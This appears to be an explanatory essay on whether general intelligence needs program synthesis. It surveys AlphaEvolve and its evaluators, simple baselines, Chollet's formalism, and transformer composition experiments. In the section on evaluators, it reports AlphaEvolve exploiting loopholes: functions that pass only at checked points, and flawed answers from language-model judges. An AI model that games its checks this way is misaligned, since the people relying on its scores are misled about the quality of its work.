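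*Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes work by teams of AI agents on programs for quantum computers. The agents ran on Gemini 4 and made one widely used subroutine 290 times faster, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法，基础运算程序最高提速290倍* (2026). They also reduced the computation needed for a fusion research calculation by a factor of 11.8.

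Matrix multiplication suggests where this kind of search reaches its limits. For large n, multiplying two n×n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations, and mathematicians have tried for decades to determine ω. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the best upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. About 60% of the improvement came from a new formulation and a better optimization method, before they used AlphaEvolve to refine that method.

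Two months later, OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, an improvement about 750 times as large (*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, 2026). The proof started from different mathematics and did not explicitly construct an algorithm, so there was no program for an evaluator to run. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) describes OpenAI's November follow-up, a machine-generated proof that ω is exactly 9/4, part of which a computer has checked. This fits what Georgiev and colleagues concluded a year earlier, that AlphaEvolve is excellent at constructions that are within reach of existing mathematics but too laborious for people to find, and probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new idea. AI systems can evidently make some advances that need such ideas too, but by finding proofs rather than by improving a program's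 score.

### How much the evolutionary search contributes

It is unclear how much of this success is due to the evolutionary part of the loop. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, spending $20 per method on each. Because AlphaEvolve is closed-source, they used a similar open-source system, ShinkaEvolve. Their simplest alternative, which repeatedly asks a language model for programs and keeps the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Another, which shows the model a random choice of earlier programs that ran successfully, matched or beat it on six.

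ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the cost, so luck may have affected individual results. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single script that broke ten records for $28, with one model call per round and no evolutionary database. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that does use evolutionary search, matched or surpassed AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with a random search on the same budget.

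If simple sampling does nearly as well as evolutionary search, most of the success must come from the language model, which makes good proposals likely, and the evaluator, which identifies them. Neither is part of the evolutionary algorithm. The model's developers trained it beforehand, and in AlphaEvolve's case the user normally writes the evaluator.

### Who supplies the score when the task is new

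AlphaEvolve cannot begin without an evaluator. Novikov and colleagues say this excludes tasks that require manual experiments. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells customers to provide working code and their own measures of performance, and warns that a plain-language description is not enough. In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, the mathematician Simon Frieder expects the system to be useful only for the "narrow slice" of tasks that people can pose as problems to solve through code.

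Writing a good evaluator can take considerable skill. One of Georgiev and colleagues' problems was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. AlphaEvolve did better with a score based on the distances between cylinders than with the more obvious count of those that touch. The distance score rewards small improvements, while the count gives no credit for moving cylinders closer together until they touch. An evaluator can also have loopholes. If it checks that a function is positive only at certain points, a program can score well with a function that is negative between them. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit gaps of this kind.

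They usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but most of their problems came from published mathematics, which already defined what counts as a better answer. Other problems can take much longer to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, because many details of what they wanted became clear only as the experiments ran.

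How a problem is formulated can matter more than the search method. One of Gideoni and colleagues' nine problems is to minimize a certain quantity. AlphaEvolve had lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all the methods in their comparison reached the same value. When they reformulated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. Hints have a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve found a top result in all three runs when its prompt included expert advice about circle packing, but in only one of three with minimal advice.

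A system that faces a new task by itself would need to get the score from another source. Sometimes the task provides one, as in ordinary program synthesis and the ARC-AGI puzzles, where the system can check its candidate programs against input-output examples.

The eleventh game from the opening example also provides a score, because it displays points, but the system would have to play the game once for every program it tests. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals for a typical problem, and few real situations allow that many attempts. Chance also makes scores less reliable, because a bad program may win and a good one may lose. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) notes that even Levin search needs a new definition for tasks that involve chance, since the same program may take a different number of steps each time it runs.

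One way around this is to write a program that simulates the game and test strategies in the simulation. The simulator can be scored automatically by how well it predicts what the system has already seen. But it may be wrong about positions the system has not yet seen, so a strategy that does well in the simulation can still fail in the real game.

Mathematical proof can replace test runs altogether. Neither ordinary computers nor today's small quantum processors can fully test some of the quantum programs that Shirobokov and colleagues' agents improved. According to 凤凰网, the agents therefore proved each improved program correct in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Researchers still chose the direction of the work and wrote the specifications, and a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, not that the specification is right.

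A language model can also act as the judge. In February, Google DeepMind (2026) described a research agent with a verifier that uses ordinary language to check proposed solutions for flaws and sends flawed ones back for revision. The agent can also report that it has failed to solve a problem. Language-model judges can assess answers that nobody has written a scoring formula for, but they make mistakes, and a search that tests thousands of programs is likely to find some of those mistakes. AlphaEvolve, for example, exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models, among other loopholes.

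## The argument that generality requires making programs

AlphaEvolve and DreamCoder make useful programs when people supply the tasks and the scores. It does not follow that a generally intelligent system has to make any. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A general agent must handle tasks that neither it nor its designers foresaw.
2. No fixed stock of task programs of feasible size covers those tasks.
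3. Covering them takes new task programs, assembled at run time from reusable parts.
4. Whatever assembles such programs is a meta-program.

If all four premises are true, a general agent needs a meta-program. This need is practical rather than logical, because premise 2 covers only machines "of feasible size". Without that limit, a machine as large as Block's table would be a counterexample.

Nobody seems to have defended the argument in this form, but several writers argue for parts of it. Chollet's 2019 paper and the 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python* support the first three premises, and the paper's formalism is relevant to the fourth. Baum (2008), in *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, argues for the second and third. Łukasz Kaiser argues for the fourth in a chapter of Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). Ruthenis, in *A Case for the Least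 Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argues mainly for the first two, and the essay's idea of a "heuristics generator" is a version of the third.

### Chollet's formalism

Chollet models learning as an exchange between a task and an "intelligent system". The task produces situations, such as positions in a game, and scores the responses to them. The system generates a task program (a "skill program", in Chollet's terms), and this program, rather than the system itself, turns each situation into a response. The program can have working memory to keep track of earlier situations.

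The training phase repeats these steps:

1. The task produces a situation.
2. The system generates a task program without having seen that situation.
3. The program responds to the situation.
4. The task scores the response and returns feedback, which may reveal all, some or none of the score.
5. The system and the task each update their internal state.

When training ends, the system generates one last program. In the evaluation phase, that program runs without the system on a new series of situations, such as new levels of the same game. Its skill is the average total score it would get over many such evaluations. Chollet separates the phases to measure what a system can do at a task at a given moment. He does not think real tests work this way, since a child taking an exam keeps adapting during it. The formalism would represent that adaptation as further training without feedback.

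A program can do perfectly in training and still fail in evaluation. Chollet measures how far apart the two are with the generalization difficulty of the task:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

Sol is the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill in the evaluation, and TrainSol is the shortest program that gets the best possible results in training. H(Sol) is the length in bits of the shortest description of Sol, the same kind of quantity as K in Legg and Hutter's formula. H(Sol | TrainSol) is the length of the shortest program that produces Sol from TrainSol as input.

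Suppose the evaluation solution takes 1,000 bits to describe, but only 300 bits given the training solution. The difficulty is then 300/1,000 = 0.3. It would be 0 if the training solution also passed the evaluation, and 1 if the training solution were no help. The formula gives the fraction of the evaluation solution that the training solution leaves unexplained, although Chollet's prose describes it as the fraction explained.

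One of Chollet's examples uses points on a line, each labeled true or false. In training, the point at −0.75 is false and the point at 0.15 is true, so one of the shortest rules that fit is "true if greater than zero". This rule mislabels an evaluation point at −0.1, which is true. A longer program, which stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one, gets it right. The shortest program that fits past examples, which synthesizers usually prefer, therefore does not always work best on new ones.

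A second version of the formula also supplies the system's initial state as input, so that designers cannot raise a system's score by building solutions into it. In simplified form, each task then adds this amount to the system's intelligence:

skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the fraction of the solution that the initial system already contains. Experience is the amount of relevant new information the system receives in training, relative to the length of the solution. Chollet averages the result over a chosen range of tasks and gives more weight to those that matter more.

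Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.3, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.5 of experience, so its skill is multiplied by 0.3/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.5. The second has to receive the same information several times, so its experience totals 1.1 and its multiplier is 0.3/(0.1 + 1.1) = 0.25. A system whose initial state contains the solutions to ten games scores almost nothing on any of them, because it has nothing left to generalize.

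For anyone who accepts this measure, premise 1 is close to being part of the definition of intelligence.

### Tasks that nobody foresaw

Another argument for premise 1 does not depend on a definition. *Deep Learning with Python* argues that no day in a person's life repeats a day that the person or any ancestor has lived. Evolution therefore could not have stored the right sequence of actions in DNA, so the brain has to generate it as the day goes on.

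Ruthenis argues that every agent has to use simplified models because it is part of a world much larger than its own mind. People do this when they think about a market without tracking every trader. But markets follow different rules from traders, and balls follow different rules from the particles they are made of, so an agent cannot know in advance what kind of model it will need next.

Nivel and Thórisson argue in *Self-Programming* that most "autonomous" systems operate in conditions that somebody described more or less fully beforehand, and that this is not enough for a system that has to adapt efficiently to unforeseen situations.

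One objection to premise 1 is that tasks can be more or less unforeseen. Chollet places systems on a scale of generalization. An image classifier that recognizes new pictures of cats shows local generalization, because its designers expected new pictures of that kind. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would show broad generalization, because it would handle surprises within one domain. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Ruthenis believes a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, but Chollet considers it a matter of degree, tied to a particular range of tasks.

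People are specialized too. According to Chollet, they are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when the goal is the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They are excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three and effectively unable to do it in four. Chollet compares this to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, a wide range by human standards, but would not survive in most of the universe.

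Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, conclude that AI researchers should stop aiming for generality. They argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way, and that it seems general to people because they cannot see their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is much worse at chess than the best computers. In their view, humans are bad at chess, and Carlsen is much less bad than the rest.

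Proponents also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which a small example can illustrate. There are 256 possible sequences of eight bits. Each choice of the first seven bits can be completed in two ways, with a 0 or a 1, so any rule that predicts the eighth bit from the first seven is right for exactly 128 of the 256 sequences. A predictor can do better than chance only if some sequences are more likely than others and its assumptions favor the likely ones.

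Goldfeder and colleagues infer that no system with finite resources could be good at everything computable. If it divided a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the amount for each would approach zero. Chollet instead infers from the same theorems that learning from data requires assumptions about that data. People learn quickly because they are born with suitable assumptions about objects, numbers, space and the goals of other agents.

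The argument about energy also assumes that learning one task does not reduce the energy needed to learn the next. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share underlying structure and can harm it when they conflict.

Goldfeder and colleagues also respond to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who have accused proponents of this position of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to Hassabis and Musk, the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people, with finite time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

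This dispute matters less to premise 1 than it seems to. In place of general intelligence, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any task people do, as well as learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks, since nobody could test an unlimited list of skills one by one. Such a system would still have to deal with tasks its designers had not prepared it for, so premise 1 still holds in substance even if researchers drop the word "general".

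Their proposal is a greater challenge to the later premises. They recommend building the strongest possible specialists and, where necessary, combining them into systems "whose coordination is engineered rather than assumed". If people do that engineering, the system may not have to compose anything itself.

### Whether a fixed stock could be enough

The usual argument for premise 2 is that fixed programs fail when the task changes. Chollet gives the example of OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it. Chollet also imagines an extreme case of skill that comes from unlimited data alone, in which a program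 masters a video game by storing situations with good responses and copying the response from the most similar stored situation.

Baum argues that ordinary software handles only situations that somebody planned for. A program that reasons from logical axioms about named objects can't conclude anything about an object that is not in its axioms. But a program that includes a physics simulation can predict from a new object's structure what will happen if it falls.

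Yet engineers have greatly expanded the stock of specialized programs. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, whom Goertzel and Pennachin quote in their preface, once complained that the field had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". A commenter on Ruthenis's essay points out that people once thought logic, mathematics, planning, strategic games, language and art all required a core of generality. AI systems then acquired these abilities one after another, and different abilities benefited from different algorithms. The commenter sees no reason to expect this pattern to stop at some threshold.

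The pattern is weaker evidence against premise 2 than against a sharp threshold. Researchers knew about all these abilities and deliberately worked on them, so their success shows how far a stock of programs can grow with outside help, but not that the stock at any given moment would cover a task nobody had thought of. However, a general agent may not need complete coverage. If engineers can add programs faster than important new kinds of task arise, a growing stock could be good enough for most purposes.

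The same commenter argues that human generality also comes from accumulating ideas. Other animals remember, pursue goals and try new strategies, perhaps with much the same learning algorithms as people. But language and culture let humans pool useful ideas over many generations. On this account, people differ from other animals mostly in the content of their minds, and no special component is needed to explain the difference.

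Ruthenis replies with a thought experiment about tic-tac-toe. A person who has forgotten the game hears the rules and has an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. The person would probably win easily. Ruthenis doubts that this would come mainly from simulating random games and learning from the results, because a person would see almost at once from the rules that the center square is valuable. According to Ruthenis, this ability to derive a strategy from a description is what makes a system general. The example shows that people can produce a strategy for a game when they have none stored. The commenter answers that it cannot show whether other animals lack the ability to use the rules, since they have no language in which to receive them.

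The size of the stock a system needs also depends on how repetitive the world is. *Deep Learning with Python* proposes the "kaleidoscope hypothesis" that experience seems endlessly novel but consists of relatively few elements in different combinations, like the patterns a kaleidoscope makes from a few glass beads. A person from the 17th century might describe a jet plane as a loud metal bird that does not flap its wings, and teachers compare electricity to water in a pipe. Intelligence would not help in a situation that had nothing in common with anything earlier.

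The hypothesis that a small set of elements can describe everything supports arguments both for and against the need to make programs. Suppose there were 1,000 elements, and each task combined five of them in a particular order. A system could easily store the elements, but there would be 10^15 possible tasks, too many to write a separate program for each. That is why Chollet emphasizes recombination. But the tasks that actually arise might be a small, repetitive subset, and a single program with blanks to fill in can handle many of them.

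Ruthenis takes the second possibility seriously. A system that can imitate a thousand authors may be able to imitate any author, including one invented during the conversation. One that has mastered a hundred board games may be able to play a new one. If the number of truly different kinds of problem is limited, this process could eventually lead to full general intelligence, though Ruthenis suspects it would be "ruinously inefficient".

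Premise 2 is hard to test because nobody knows how many kinds of problem there are. Ruthenis notes that a game that looks new may be so similar to two familiar ones that a system can play it by blending their strategies. Inventing a new field of science would be more convincing, but Ruthenis expects only a strongly superhuman system to manage that. In the same 2023 essay, Ruthenis also observes that language models had made no scientific breakthroughs. That is no longer true of AI, as the machine-generated proof about matrix multiplication shows. But the proof does not settle premise 2, because it doesn't show whether the system used ready-made methods or built new ones as it worked.

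### Assembling programs from parts

*Deep Learning with Python* divides intelligence into two processes. The first extracts reusable abstractions from experience, and the second quickly recombines them into a model of the current situation. The textbook envisions future AI systems sharing a global library of program components. When a system wrote similar subroutines for several tasks, it would add a general version to the library for every other system to use. The library would resemble DreamCoder's, but it would cover every domain and keep growing while the systems were in use.

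Baum defines understanding a domain as "the ability to rapidly produce programs to deal with new problems". Building each program from basic instructions would usually take too long. The search becomes manageable if the system can divide a problem into about half a dozen subproblems and solve each by combining a handful of existing modules. This saves work for the same reason that finding the two pieces of a six-call program separately takes less work than finding the whole program at once.

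Baum proposes separating concepts from modules to make the right parts easier to find. A concept is a name for a useful function, and a module is the code that carries it out. People can say which concept they need at a given point and give examples of it, even though they have no access to the code in their heads. Designers would therefore supply the concepts, and an automatic search would produce the modules. Later searches could then use each finished module as a new instruction.

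Much of Baum's evidence comes from biology. Genes contain a compact plan for the bones of a limb, but no separate plans for its muscles, nerves and blood vessels, which grow toward places where they can be useful. If a mutation changes the bones, the rest of the limb adapts, so random mutations often produce something that works, such as a fly with a second pair of wings in place of its balancing organs. Baum concludes that evolution itself understands, according to this definition.

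The biological evidence supports reusable parts better than it supports assembly at run time. Evolution found its designs over many generations, using about 10^44 creatures by an estimate Baum cites. An agent with a new problem gets far fewer attempts. Baum's paper also outlines a system but does not test it, and the plan depends on human designers to guide how modules are built.

There may also be ways to produce a new task program without assembling it from parts. *Deep Learning with Python* describes one, test-time training, in which a network receives a few examples of a task and adjusts some of its parameters in small steps to reduce its error on them. The adjusted network is a new task program in the broad sense, because it can carry out a task that the original network could not. But the method changes parameters within an existing structure instead of joining parts into a new one.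 All the top entries in the 2024 competition on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles used either test-time training or a search at run time.

According to the textbook, the two methods suit different problems. A network can learn to sort lists of five numbers, but it needs a huge number of examples, still makes occasional mistakes and has to be trained again for lists of ten. A few lines of Python can sort a list of any length. To recognize handwritten digits, a programmer could write thousands of lines that count loops and measure shapes and might get 90% of the digits right, whereas a trained network does much better with less effort. Chollet therefore expects a complete system to use both methods, with pattern recognition suggesting which programs are worth trying.

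These are differences in efficiency, and according to the textbook, the two approaches lie on a spectrum. With enough parameters, a continuous function can imitate a discrete program, just as a polynomial with enough terms can pass through any set of points. The sorting example makes it likely that a system benefits from exact, reusable parts when it has few examples and the task requires precise steps. It doesn't show that every unforeseen task meets these conditions.

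Planning is another possibility. Goldfeder and colleagues favor systems with a world model, which predicts how the system's surroundings will change. Such a system can try out actions in simulation and choose a sequence that reaches its goal, even if it has never performed the task. The planner could be a fixed program, but its plans would still be programs in the broad sense, as Beth's route to the shop was. Planning therefore fits premise 3 if actions count as reusable parts. But the more loosely we define "program" and "part", the easier the premise is to satisfy and the less it restricts how a general system must work.

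### Whether the conclusion is true by definition

Kaiser's argument for premise 4, in Goertzel and Pennachin's collection, relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything computable. If so, any method for solving a class of problems is equivalent to some program, and learning a new method amounts to finding a program with the right properties. To find a way of sorting cards, for instance, one would write the requirement that the cards come out in the right order as a logical formula, then look for a program that provably satisfies it.

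Kaiser describes an algorithm that does this in principle. It starts with a limit on length, lists every program and proof within that limit, and checks whether any proof shows that one of the programs satisfies the formula. If not, it raises the limit and tries again. It eventually finds a solution whenever a provable one exists, though Kaiser admits that even the best computers would take far too long. Most of the chapter therefore describes a more convenient programming language, in which a person could guide the search.

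Under the Church–Turing thesis, one can describe any method as a program, but this does not show that a learner found the method by searching through programs or joining parts together. By Kaiser's reasoning, a child who learns to sort cards has found a program, whatever happened in the child's brain, so everything that learns would be a meta-program.

Chollet's formalism has the same consequence. Under it, an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the trained network is the program it generated. The table that stores situations and copies the response to the nearest one would also qualify, because each new entry changes how the table responds and so in effect generates a new task program. *Self-Programming = Learning about* (2011) acknowledges that it is hard to draw a line between self-programming and ordinary learning, and looks for a mathematical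 criterion. Thórisson and colleagues tried to draw the line by excluding systems that only adjust parameters, but they also counted reinforcement learning, which often only adjusts parameters.

If every learner is a meta-program, premise 4 is true but rules out little more than systems that never learn. Chollet's measure can still separate these learners, because it depends on how much experience they need. The table does well only after encountering a large share of the possible situations, while a better learner can write a good task program after a few examples. The demanding requirement is therefore to make good programs from little information, and a meta-program may not meet it.

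The commenter also objects that Turing completeness, which Ruthenis uses as a model for the sharp line around general intelligence, is a very low bar. Some computers with only one instruction are Turing-complete. So is Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbors. Recurrent neural networks, which feed their own results back in as input, may have had what they needed to cross the threshold around 1995. If general intelligence has a threshold like this, AI may have passed it long ago, and all the important progress since then would have come from better programs and more knowledge.

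Ruthenis replies that a system also needs an algorithm that can plan with any new concept. The commenter answers that such algorithms already exist in theory. AIXI plans with every computable model of the world, but practical approximations of it have not brought improvements comparable to those from other advances.

Ruthenis argues that general planning is worthwhile only when a system already has a complicated model of the world and a large collection of heuristics. With a simple model, specialized methods are more efficient. This would explain why researchers did not discover the algorithm by hand decades ago, but it also makes the theory harder to test. A weak general intelligence would rely mostly on stored heuristics, and Ruthenis acknowledges that it would be very hard to distinguish from an advanced system that had only heuristics. Ruthenis eventually suggested that the discussion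 could not get much further without mathematical models and experiments.

Thórisson and colleagues don't need such a threshold, because they say only that self-programming enables different degrees of generality, not that generality requires it. On this view, a robot that can use its path-finding program as a step in a plan to fetch keys is more general than one that can only run the program from start to finish.

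## Whether a network with fixed weights can compose programs

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer represents each token of a text as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed series of layers. In each layer, attention updates a token's numbers using those of other tokens. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the model makes one for each token it writes. Its weights normally stay the same throughout, whatever the task. If it can use only the programs already stored in those weights, it cannot meet the third premise's requirement to assemble new ones at run time.

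### Chollet's retrieval charge

In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet compares a trained model to a database. By learning to predict the next token across a web-sized collection of text, a model acquires millions of small text-processing programs, stored as "vector functions", or operations on lists of numbers. A prompt is the address of one of these programs, which the model can fetch and apply to new text. But he writes that such models "have zero ability to recombine what they know at test time".

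The stored programs lie in a continuous space, so a prompt can also point to somewhere between two of them. Chollet uses this to explain why users have to experiment with wording. Replacing "rewrite" with "rephrase" adds no information about the task, but the new prompt points to a slightly different place in that space and so produces a different answer.

Some of the evidence comes from language models' mistakes. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. A trick question in which both weights are one kilo is common on the web, and the model repeated its answer. The textbook also reports that language models without access to a calculator or code added large numbers with only about 70% accuracy, and did better when the digits were common. Chollet infers that they were guessing from similar sums instead of carrying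 digits.

One of the textbook's examples of retrieval looks like composition. Chollet says that when a user asks for a pirate-style explanation of how to sort a list in Python, the model retrieves the sorting method, then retrieves a style program and runs it. Using one program's result as the input to another is composition, though a very simple case.

Chollet also makes an exception for test-time adaptation, which is search or further learning during the task. The textbook counts written reasoning as a form of it, since a model can search through possible reasoning steps in ordinary language. It credits o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI previewed in December 2024, with the first signs of genuine fluid intelligence. Written reasoning doesn't require changing the weights. The criticism therefore applies to models that answer directly, and whether a network with fixed weights can compose programs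 depends largely on what writing out the reasoning adds.

### Text as a programming language

In a comment on their own essay, Ruthenis expected that a generally intelligent system would almost certainly need some ability to reprogram itself while running. A commenter asked how training could produce that in present-day networks, and suggested that it might create weights that treat English text as a programming language, so that the model could choose words that also controlled its own behavior on the next forward pass. The commenter thought this was too exotic to be what Ruthenis meant. Ruthenis replied that it was close, but considered transformers unlikely to be capable of general intelligence at all. If they were, Ruthenis thought, it would take something about that exotic.

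Reasoning models now routinely do a more ordinary version of this. A model may write that it will find the area of a field and then divide that area by the number of farmers. In later passes, the model reads that sentence and carries out its steps. The text is then a program in the broad sense, and the fixed weights are its interpreter. This doesn't settle whether a model can write the right program for an unfamiliar problem.

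### What a transformer can compute

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the input is, though it can do a great deal in parallel within each step. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2022 that if the network's numbers have limited precision, everything it can compute in one pass belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve.

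Exact addition is in TC⁰, and a transformer could do it in about three layers. The first layer adds the two digits in each column. For each column, the second layer finds the nearest column to the right whose sum isn't 9, and there is a carry into the original column if that sum is 10 or more. The third layer adds the carries. Chollet argues that transformers make errors in addition because a chain of continuous transformations is poorly suited to step-by-step logic. But such a network can represent the exact method, at least up to some maximum length, so the errors are better evidence about what networks learn in training than about what they can represent.

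Other problems seem to be out of reach. Suppose someone puts a ball under one of five cups, swaps pairs of cups a thousand times and asks where the ball is. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer of fixed depth can answer in one pass for sequences of swaps of every length. The task becomes easy if the model can write down the ball's position after each swap, because each pass then handles only one swap.

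Written steps add sequential computation and memory. In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can imitate any finite automaton. If the number can grow as any polynomial in that length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

*Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt. Earlier proofs allowed a different transformer for each function, but here the weights stay the same and the prompt describes the program, as with a universal Turing machine. The proof uses weights designed for the purpose and assumes unlimited room to write, whereas real models can read only a limited amount of text at once.

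In 2024, Dale Schuurmans and colleagues found a prompt that made Gemini 1.5 Pro, an ordinary trained model, follow each of the 2,027 rules of a simulated universal machine. This shows that training can produce a universal interpreter, given enough external memory. But the researchers supplied the rules, and such a model still needs something to write the program.

### Why training may not find the program

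Training adjusts weights in small steps, each of which should improve the model's results a little. For some programs, however, the results don't improve as the model gets close to the right one. Suppose a model has to determine whether a row of 20 random bits contains an odd number of ones. A program that correctly tracks 19 of the bits and ignores the other is nearly complete, but it is right only half the time, which is no better than guessing. Some setting of the weights implements the exact program, but the scores provide little guidance for finding it.

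Shortcuts are another obstacle. If a memorized pattern gets the training examples right, further training puts little pressure on the model to replace it with a general method. Reinforcement learning has a related problem, because it cannot reinforce a correct solution that the model never produces.

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) assumes that language models can express any algorithm and examines whether a learner could find the right combination of skills from examples. There are too many combinations to learn one by one, so the learner has to learn the skills and infer from a few examples how to combine them. In the paper's experiments, success depended on recognizing that a task combined skills and on matching each skill to the right step.

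### How to tell retrieval from composition

Suppose a model has learned two functions, f and g, but was never trained on g(f(x)), where the output of f becomes the input of g. If the model only retrieves, it should fail at this combination however well it computes f and g separately, and its accuracy on other combinations should depend on how often they appeared in training. If it interpolates, it should succeed on combinations similar to the trained ones, and its accuracy should fall steadily as the similarity decreases.

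If a network with fixed weights composes programs, its accuracy should depend mainly on how well it performs each step. A model that gets each function right 90% of the time, with independent errors, should get 81% of two-function problems right, 73% of three-function problems and 66% of four-function problems. Changing the intermediate value f(x), either in the text or inside the network, should change the final answer accordingly.

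These tests work only if researchers know what was in the training data. Nobody can check every combination in a web-sized collection of text, so many later experiments use invented functions or symbols.

### Function vectors

A model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. After "hot, cold; tall, short; fast", it continues with "slow". One explanation of this in-context learning is that the examples select a program that the model already has. In mathematical form, the probability of an answer y to a new input x is

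P(y | x, examples) = Σₕ P(y | x, h) · P(h | examples)

where the sum runs over candidate programs h. Each new example shifts weight toward the programs that fit it. If the sum covers only programs that training has stored, this is selection. The formula itself doesn't require that, since h could equally be a program the model puts together from the examples.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found something like Chollet's vector functions. The researchers gave GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, many prompts containing examples of one task, such as words and their opposites. They measured which of the model's attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention, most helped restore the right answer when the examples were scrambled. They then summed the average outputs of about ten of these heads to get one vector for each task.

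Inserting a task's vector into the model's middle layers while it processed a prompt without examples often made the model perform the task. Over six tasks, accuracy rose from about 5% to more than 50%. The vector therefore carries the task from one context to another, as an address would if the program were already in the weights.

Todd and colleagues also added and subtracted vectors to make new ones. This worked for some combined tasks, such as giving the capital of the last country in a list, but not for others. The successes suggest that some stored functions have parts that can be recombined, although the researchers, rather than the network, did the recombining.

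### Multi-step problems in 2023

Chollet cites *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) to support the claim that language models are "entirely incapable of performing function composition". The study tested models on long multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimization problem, and represented each problem as a graph of elementary steps. GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, but only 4% of products of two four-digit numbers.

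Accumulating errors don't easily explain a drop this large. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes sixteen. If each product carried the same independent risk of error, accuracy would have fallen only from 59% to about 39%. After Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on a very large number of multiplications, it was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had practiced but failed on larger ones. When models were right, their training data was more likely to contain the same chain of steps, as we would expect if the models were retrieving those steps.

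The results are better evidence that fixed-weight networks compose programs unreliably than that they cannot compose them at all. The models tested had also not been trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length. Later experiments have studied such training directly.

### Whether reinforcement learning teaches composition

Early results with reinforcement learning were discouraging. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and excluded every problem that needed two skills together. The models often reached more than 69% accuracy on the separate skills, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem combined two.

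*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included compositions of functions in the training. The researchers wrote 25 functions that transform strings of text, for example by removing the vowels or reversing the order, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. An 8-billion-weight Llama model first learned each function separately. It then practiced predicting the output of one function applied to the output of another, without seeing the definitions, and was rewarded only for a correct final answer. The researchers tested it on combinations that had not appeared in this second stage.

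When the model practiced only single functions, its accuracy on three functions applied in sequence stayed near zero. With practice on pairs, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three functions and from 1% to 15% on four, although the model had never practiced either length. Yuan and colleagues compared this reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate its own correct solutions. Using the same pairs, rejection fine-tuning reached only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on three functions, while reinforcement learning reached 64% and 27%.

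A network that relied purely on retrieval wouldn't be expected to succeed on new and longer combinations, but accuracy on these was also lower than reliable composition would give. An accuracy of 64% on two functions implies about 80% per function, which should give 51% on three and 41% on four. Part of the shortfall may be due to functions that lengthen the text, since these make later steps harder. Practice on pairs also changed the types of error. Before it, more than half of the responses to three-function problems ignored the combination altogether. Afterwards none did, and the most common problem, in 55% of responses, was a mistake in carrying out a single function.

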